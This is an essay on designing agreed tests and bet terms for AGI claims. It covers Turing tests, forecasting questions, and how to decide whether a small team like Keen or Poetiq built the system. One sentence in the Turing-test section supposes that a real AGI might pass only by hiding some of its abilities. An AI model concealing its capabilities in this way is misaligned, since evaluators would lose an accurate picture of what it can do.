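Astra probably has the strongest case on the proof task, since it has put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form. Solving the problem may also satisfy the discovery task, if the judges count a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery and think this one was cheap enough. Astra also learns unfamiliar games quickly. It finished 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels in fewer moves than the typical person, though these are small turn-based puzzles and the bet requires "almost any new video game". The evidence on legal briefs is weaker. A company that sells AI to lawyers praised Astra's legal work at the launch, but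 Astra still makes things up in 4.2% of tests, so it might well cite a court case that doesn't exist.

Brundage wins only if an AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them, the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, require work good enough to win the highest prizes, and he needs at least one of these three. Hardly any human could do eight, and Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

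The two men said only that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which seems right. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it. If AI can do only seven of the tasks at the end of 2027, Marcus will win the bet, even though an AI might exist that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

Brundage accepted unfavourable stakes. He gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus asked readers not to infer his own beliefs from these odds. Both have promised to donate the money whatever happens, so the winner gains only the right to choose where all $22,000 goes.

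Even these terms needed repairs. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, because a proof may rely on earlier results that nobody has put into checkable form. Marcus and Brundage then limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and suggested a test of 20 papers from different fields, all of which the AI must get right. This is stricter than it sounds. If an AI succeeds on 95% of such papers, and its failures are independent, its chance of getting all 20 is

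0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36, or about 36%.

An AI with an independent 99% chance of getting each paper right has about an 82% chance of getting all 20 right. The judges would have to decide whether an AI that gets 19 right has really failed at the task.

The second list left out the kitchen task because Brundage had paid less attention to robots and neither man wanted the bet to depend on advances in hardware. Marcus then helped write a third standard, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which divides intelligence into ten abilities taken from research on human cognition and gives each a tenth of the total score. Forrester accuses Marcus of switching from that definition to the ten tasks when he answered Huang. The complaint is partly fair, since a system could meet one standard and fail the other. But Marcus had published both before Astra existed, so anyone can hold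 him to them.

### Fixing the procedure

The bettors can also agree on how a test will be run without choosing the questions in advance. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the terms on the Long Bets website describe the test in detail.

Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the three people.

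This test is far more demanding than a short conversation. A chatbot that can fool a stranger for five minutes may not fool a judge who spends two hours trying to expose it. The test also leaves little to argue about, because the judges vote on what they saw and nobody has to interpret the word "intelligence". But someone has to be ranked last, so a computer exactly as convincing as the three people could still come last by chance.

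A more basic problem is that the test rewards seeming human. An AI that immediately answered a hard mathematics question would give itself away, so a real AGI might fail unless it hid some of its abilities. Carmack's digital toddler would also fail, because a judge would quickly notice that it couldn't hold an adult conversation.

Metaculus' main question on AGI combines a procedure of this kind with fixed tests. It asks when someone will build, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

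- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send pictures and sound as well as text
- put together a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems on APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

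About 1,900 people had forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus by June 2026, when their estimate was December 2032. The estimate predates Astra by three months, so it doesn't show what forecasters thought of the declarations. They may also have been forecasting progress in robotics as much as in intelligence. A system could do every office job and still fail because it couldn't build the car that the Metaculus question requires. The Marcus–Brundage terms don't have this requirement.

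The Metaculus question doesn't require the builder to be large, so a small team could settle it. But the team would have to announce its success, and its machine would need adult knowledge. If Keen produced a conscious, teachable machine in 2030 that couldn't do multiplication, the machine would meet the milestone Carmack described but not the criteria for closing the question.

### Signs that a small team might never show

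In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought that AGI was only a few years away. They didn't try to define AGI. They listed seven signs that it was getting close, and would lose if two or more of them occurred in time:

- 80% or more in every subject on MMLU
- a training run costing $1 billion, or using more than 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations
- 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
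- 80% on the hardest problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away about as fast as a person, without breaking any
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles.

They wrote rules for each. For example, they would price a training run at the lowest rate among three large cloud companies, adjusted for inflation. If there was a dispute over whether the robot met the conditions, they would e-mail the lead researcher to ask.

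The second sign is a proxy that can miss a small team, because it measures spending and the team may claim that AGI doesn't need so much. Byrnes imagines training a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. At the price quoted earlier, that training would cost about $13,000, and a $1 billion run would cost about 77,000 times as much. If he is right, a few people could build AGI while spending far too little to meet this sign, and the largest companies could meet it and still not have AGI. The last sign excludes small teams entirely, since only Tesla could meet it.

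The list as a whole is fairer, because anyone could produce the other five signs and two would be enough. But most of the rules require a public document or video, so a team that kept its AGI secret might produce none of the signs.

Two people accepted. One bet $500 against $500 that the signs would appear by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger, who later made the offer to Samo Burja, bet $1,500 against $500 that they would appear by 2030, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, so the bet ended two years before its first deadline.

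Barnett then explained what had gone wrong. When he finally looked through the MATH problems, he found about 80% needed only routine calculation. The best earlier score, 6.9%, had made the set look very hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. Some programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. The training-run sign would be met if an existing trend continued, because spending on computing that doubles every six months grows 128-fold in three and a half years. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

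Losing the bet didn't convince him that AGI was close in the sense he cared about. He wrote that if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his middle estimate had moved in two years from about 2030 to 2025. If AGI meant radically transforming human life, his estimate had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy, and had said much the same soon after making the bet. The signs were supposed to be things that would be easy for an AI close to AGI, but they turned out to be easy for AIs that were much further away as well.

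### Tests that can only refute

A donor can reject a false claim without a complete definition of AGI by finding something that any AGI could do and the system in question can't. ARC Prize treats its benchmark roughly like this. It expects an AGI to solve the games in the standard set-up, so failure counts against a system. But it said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. By that standard, Astra's 62.7% was a reason to doubt that it was AGI, and a score of 99.9% in the same set-up would only have removed that reason.

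Toby Walsh's offer to eat his hat has the same form. One clear example of something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't would be enough to cast doubt on the claim that Astra can do whatever people do.

Failing such a test shows that a system is not AGI only if every AGI would pass it. *A Bad Definition of AGI* argues that the test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues may not meet this condition, because some AGIs might get full marks while others don't. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, partly because the testers had switched off its external tools. An AGI might have a poor built-in memory but manage well with notes and searches, as many people do.

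Hendrycks and colleagues switched them off because, they argue, a system can use its strengths to work around a serious weakness and so create "a brittle illusion of general capability". A person who can't remember yesterday, for example, may manage at home with a notebook but still be unable to hold down a job. Similarly, which of Astra's two scores someone prefers depends on whether they think a mind should include its memory (99.9%) or want to see what the model can do with only its own notes (62.7%).

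The test should focus on abilities that both sides agree any AGI must have. For Carmack's toddler, that might be learning a simple new game within an hour and still remembering it a week later, which Keen's programs can't yet do. If both sides accepted the test in advance, believers couldn't dismiss a failure, but critics wouldn't have to call a program AGI just because it passed.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a fixed test for AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt quickly to something new. He thinks the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". Developers can prepare for any list of tasks once they have seen it, and an AI built to do ten things may be unable to do an eleventh.

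*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* suggests leaving the tasks out of the agreement. In its Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs any experience they like and doesn't reveal it beforehand to the AI or to the person taking the same test. A team can't train for a task it has never seen, so success is better evidence of generality than a high score on a published benchmark.

If judges choose the tasks, neither side knows exactly what it has agreed to. A harsh judge could set a task that most people would fail, and a friendly one could set something easy. Giving the same task to ordinary people helps, because the AI then has to match them rather than the judge's idea of what is reasonable. The two sides could also agree beforehand on how to choose the judges, how long the test lasts, what software and help the AI may use, and how many people it has to match. The judges could write the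 tasks on the day of the bet and seal them, so that nobody could later accuse them of making the test harder because the AI had turned out to be good.

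## Fixing in advance who counts as the builder

Two judges could agree that a system is AGI and still disagree about whether a small team built it. Suppose a program built by a twelve-person company passes a sealed test in 2029, a month after Meta bought the company. The program runs on Google's newest model, and several thousand AI agents wrote most of it. One judge might count only the twelve people as the builders, while the other also counts Google, Meta and the agents.

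An attribution condition is the part of a resolution condition that specifies who must have built the system. A prediction about OpenAI hardly needs one, because few people would dispute who built OpenAI's model. But a small-team claim is about the builder as well as the machine, so the condition must specify how to measure the builder's size.

### Counting people, money and chips

The size of a team depends on which roles are counted. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks AI researchers and engineers. Zeki leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, which makes sense for studying the market in talent. But in early 2023 Keen had three people, Carmack, an engineer and a chief financial officer. Applied strictly, Zeki's rule would exclude Carmack as an executive and count only the engineer.

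OpenAI's figure of 4,500 employees covers the whole company. Fortune (2026) lists sales among the main areas where OpenAI planned to hire. Comparing Keen's researchers with OpenAI's entire staff therefore exaggerates the difference in team size.

Payrolls also leave people out. A team of 20 could pay an agency for 2,000 people to write training examples, and one judge would then count 20 people and another 2,020. An open-source project like Goertzel's OpenCog can take code from volunteers. To prevent such disagreements, the condition could count everyone who worked on the system for more than, say, 40 hours, whether or not the team paid them. Volunteers who fixed a single bug wouldn't count, and neither would people who only did the accounts.

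A small team can also be part of a very large company. For example, the members of NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, worked for Nvidia. If a dozen Google researchers built AGI, they would be a small team, but they would have Google's money, chips and colleagues. Most people who make small-team claims have an independent group in mind, so the condition should require the team to be independent.

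The condition should cap spending on the system as well as the number of people, since SSI has about 50 staff but has raised at least $7 billion. It should price computing at the public rental rate, because otherwise a friendly company could lend the team a data centre for free and none of it would count towards the cap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* makes a similar distinction by listing contest entries separately, because they run under strict limits on computing.

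### Poetiq's six people

Poetiq is the best real-world test of these rules so far. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in June 2025, and about six months later it took first place on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The company had a team of six, according to one of its investors, and describes itself as "on the fastest path to AGI" (Poetiq, 2026). The news outlet Puck reports that it spent a total of $40,000 on hardware.

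That bill excludes what Google spent on training Gemini 3 Pro, the language model Poetiq used. Poetiq's software checks and refines a language model's answers. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% with Poetiq's software. ARC Prize credits both companies, describing the winning system as "built on Gemini 3 Pro and authored by Poetiq", but doesn't say how much each contributed.

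If we simply subtract, Poetiq supplied 23 of the 54 points, or about 43%. But its software would have scored nothing without a language model, so Google could claim to have been essential to all 54. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages over the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Gemini adds 31 points if it comes first and 54 if it comes second, while Poetiq adds 0 or 23:

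Gemini: (31 + 54) / 2 = 42.5 points

Poetiq: (0 + 23) / 2 = 11.5 points

This gives Poetiq about a fifth of the credit. That is probably too little, because the calculation treats Gemini as irreplaceable even though Poetiq's software also works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a few days later, Poetiq switched to it and scored 75% on the public version of the puzzles. Brockman congratulated Poetiq on beating the human baseline "with gpt-5.2", his own company's model.

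Small teams did much worse when they couldn't use the large companies' best models. The best entry in the official contest scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the contest entries faced a different set of hidden puzzles and had far less computing power.

Poetiq's lead was also brief. By February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro could score 88.1% with no help, and another company, Imbue (2026), used its own software to raise this to 95.1%. This removed more than half of the model's errors, whereas Poetiq had removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

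Six people got the top score, but they built only part of the system that earned it. I don't think their result supports the old claim that a few people in a basement could do without a large company. If someone reaches AGI in the same way, people will have the same argument about whether a small team built it, with much more at stake.

Either of two rules could fix in advance who counts as the builder. A strict rule would bar the system from containing or calling any model that another organisation trained. A permissive rule would allow any model that the public can rent. A compromise would allow outside models only if they fail the test without the team's software. With a pass mark of 50%, Poetiq would have met the compromise, because Gemini 3 Pro failed alone and passed with Poetiq's software. However, a team could also meet it by raising a model's score from 49% to 50%.

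### Downloaded models and AI agents

A team that downloads a model doesn't depend on its maker in the way Poetiq depended on Google. It can run the model on its own computers and retrain it, and the maker can't switch it off. One judge might compare this to using a free operating system, or to using the transformer, which start-ups aren't expected to reinvent.

Another judge might object that the download contains the results of a huge amount of computing. At the price quoted earlier, the computing to train GPT-4 would cost about $13 million, two-thirds of everything Keen had raised by early 2023. A fair condition could add the cost of training any downloaded model to the team's own spending. Companies often keep such figures secret, so the condition would have to specify whose estimate to use.

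Judges may also disagree about whether AI agents count towards the size of a team. If five people direct 5,000 agents, one judge will say that five people built the system and that the agents were tools, like any other software. The other will say that the team had the labour of 5,000 engineers, and could add that if the agents were as good as engineers, the company that made them had already done most of the work of building artificial general intelligence.

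Trying to count agents would be hopeless, because a program can start a thousand copies of itself and close them a second later. Their computing bill is easier to check. If an agent costs $2 an hour, running 5,000 of them all year costs

5,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $88 million.

A spending cap therefore limits agents without anybody having to decide whether they are staff. The cap will allow more agents as prices fall, so a team in 2030 might get ten times as much help for the same money as a team today.

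### Which date should count

DeepMind had three founders in 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. It had 4,013 employees in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026). Another common figure is about 6,000 for 2025. Part of the gap may arise because Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, so a count could cover the original company or the merged one. Two judges using different sources could therefore differ by about 2,000 people on DeepMind's size.

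When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, it named nine research and technical staff, along with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 employees. Its 2019 paper on GPT-2 had six authors, its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31, and its 2023 list of contributors to GPT-4 had nearly 300 names.

If team size were measured at a company's founding, and Huang is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, then a team of about a dozen people built it. That can't be what anyone means, since almost every company starts small. Measuring only at the date of success would be unfair to the claim, because twenty people might do all the research and then hire 300 more to sell the product before judges confirm that it is AGI.

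I would count only people who worked on the system. The limit on team size has to apply from the date of the claim to the date the system passes, because successful laboratories grow quickly. Zeki found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, a team of 50 would grow to about 750 people in four years.

A defender might object that this counts success against a team, because any team making real progress will attract money and hire people. That is true, but the defender is then predicting that a team which is small now will build AGI, perhaps after it has become large. DeepMind's founders could have made that prediction in 2010. An investor might care more about that prediction than about the small-team claim, but it leaves open whether a few people are enough to build AGI.

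### If someone buys the team

If Meta had succeeded in buying SSI in 2025 and the same 50 people had then finished an AGI with Meta's chips, one judge would credit SSI and another would credit Meta.

Two Manifold markets have conflicting rules on who gets credit. In the market on who will first reveal human-level AGI, credit goes to whoever leads the core research, even if a new owner provides the money and infrastructure. If there is no clear leader, the option higher on the list wins, which favors the large companies at the top. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* would instead have split the result between two listed companies that merged.

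Deciding who led the research could be very hard after two groups have worked together for a year. A simpler rule is to keep the test running after a sale and count the buyer's staff and computing power towards the same limits. If Meta buys the team and adds 500 engineers, the team is no longer small, whoever is in charge.

This is also better than cancelling the bet when a company is sold, because a failing company could then sell itself to save its supporters from losing. Treating every sale as a failure would be just as bad, since a company may attract a buyer because it is close to success.

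A large company can also hire a team's best people without buying the team's company. Gross, for example, left SSI for Meta. Others leave to start their own lab, as Sutton and Javed did when they left Keen to start Oak Lab. The condition should specify whether a prediction about a company still applies to that company after its researchers leave, or applies to the researchers wherever they go.

### What forecasting sites ask

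Metaculus has a question directly about who will develop the first AGI, though the answer options are mostly large companies. The June and November figures both come from Metaculus.

| Builder | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 21.6% |

"Other" had 10.5% in June. Anthropic gained almost nine points in seven months, while OpenAI's percentage hardly changed. The number of people forecasting on Metaculus rose from 78 in June to 98 by October. The June percentages predate Astra's launch.

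The 10.5% is only an upper limit on small teams' chances, because "Other" could include a government or a large company. If small teams account for a fifth of that figure, their chance is about 2%. Even if 40 neolabs shared the whole 10.5%, each would average about 0.26%. The limit is approximate, because a small team that Google bought before it built AGI might count as Alphabet.

Catch-all options sometimes win. The correct answer to Good Judgment Open's question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* was "Another organization". Forecasters had given it 28%, one point less than OpenAI. But that answer doesn't show how large the winner was, so anyone using it as evidence for small teams would have to look up who won and who employed them.

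Other questions ask what type of organisation will build AGI. In MaxR's 2024 question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, the probability for universities was 4%. In companion questions, it was 10% for governments, 10% for non-profits and 89% for companies run for profit. These add up to 113%, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because a university group can also be part of a government project. By October 2026, for-profit companies were at 87% and government projects at 11%. Keen and Alphabet are both for-profit companies, so these categories don't separate small teams from large ones.

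No forecasting site appears to have a question about the size of the team, and none of the AGI questions Metaculus listed in October covered it. One would be easy to write, such as "Will the organisation that builds the first AGI have fewer than 100 staff on the day it announces it?" The answers would be the first direct forecasts of whether the first-builder claim is true.

Some existing rules would exclude certain small teams. Solflare's market on AGI announcements accepts a private company only if at least two news organisations on its list have covered the company's finances or profile. Four unknown people would need that coverage before their announcement could count, and a group of volunteers would be excluded because it isn't a company.

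### Being first and doing it at all

Once a large laboratory has built AGI, a small team's later success may show only that costs have fallen. Suppose the first AGI costs $10 billion, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be

$10 billion / 3<sup>5</sup> ≈ $41 million,

which is less than the $45.8 million that Poetiq has raised. A small team that built AGI then would prove that a small team can. But it would hardly vindicate those who said in 2000 that a few clever people had no need of a large company, because a large company would have gone first and paid for the expensive part.

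The later team would also know that artificial general intelligence could be built. It might have read the first laboratory's papers, hired its researchers or trained a system on its model's answers.

A second success shows more if it was independent of the first. If Oak Lab built an AGI in 2031 that ran on 20 watts and took nothing from language models, that would be strong evidence for Sutton's approach, even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI five years earlier. A team that finished a month behind a large laboratory would also deserve most of the credit for being first, since a month is too short to copy much. The condition should therefore have separate entries for whether the team succeeded, who had succeeded before it, and what it took from them.

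### A condition for Keen

Even a carefully worded claim needs an agreed judge. During Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed the words but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, the betting site Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while another site, Kalshi, read its own rules more strictly. People had traded more than $57 million on the two markets.

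The condition below is an illustration. I chose its limits, and neither Carmack nor Keen has made this prediction or agreed to these terms.

**Keen Technologies will build AGI by 31 December 2030.**

- **Team:** No more than 50 people may work on the system for over 40 hours each between 1 January 2027 and the day it passes the test. Employees, contractors and volunteers all count. People who do only legal, financial or office work don't.
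- **Money:** Keen may spend no more than $100 million on the system, counting from the company's founding. The judges price all computing at public rental rates, including any that Keen gets free and any that AI agents use.
- **Other companies' models:** The system may not contain a model that another organisation trained, or call one during the test. Keen may use other companies' AI to write code and plan experiments.
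- **Test:** The judges write 20 varied tasks that an adult can do at a computer within a day, and seal them when both sides sign. Ten office workers attempt the same tasks. The system passes if it does at least 18 of them as well as the typical worker.
- **Judges:** Each side picks one judge, and those two pick a third. They may inspect Keen's payroll and computing bills in confidence. A majority decides by 30 June 2031.
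- **Merger:** If another organisation buys Keen, its people and computing count towards the same limits. If Keen's researchers leave, their work elsewhere doesn't count.
- **Secrecy:** If Keen hasn't let the judges test the system by the deadline, the answer is no, whatever anyone learns later.
- **Order:** Keen doesn't have to be first. The judges record whether anyone else has already passed an equivalent test, and whether Keen used their methods.

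This test, like Kapor and Kurzweil's, would exclude Carmack's digital toddler. The secrecy rule will also sometimes give the wrong answer, because Keen might build an AGI and decide to hide it. I accept that error because otherwise a believer could always claim that an AGI had been built in secret.

Suppose twelve people at Keen write software around Gemini, as Poetiq did, and the combination passes 19 of the 20 tasks. Keen would not count as the builder, because the system calls Google's model.

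Suppose instead that the twelve spend $60 million and use Gemini agents for two years to design and train a new model. The finished system contains no part of Gemini, so the answer is yes, even if all the important ideas came from the agents. Some of Keen's training text would probably also have come from other companies' models, as much of the text on the internet now does, and the condition doesn't specify whether that matters.

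A sale would be harder to judge. Suppose that Meta buys Keen in 2029, when Keen has 12 people and has spent $30 million. Meta adds 20 engineers and $50 million of computing, and the system passes in 2030. The project is within both limits, with 32 people and $80 million, so the answer is yes. But Meta supplied most of the people, and under Manifold's rule it might get the credit.

The judges could also disagree about whom to count. Keen's system would run on data-centre management software that thousands of Meta's employees had written before the sale. One judge could exclude those employees because they had never worked on the system, while another could include them because it couldn't have run without their software. The two sides could add a rule that general tools don't count, but the judges would then have to decide whether a program that Meta wrote to train its own models was a general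 tool.
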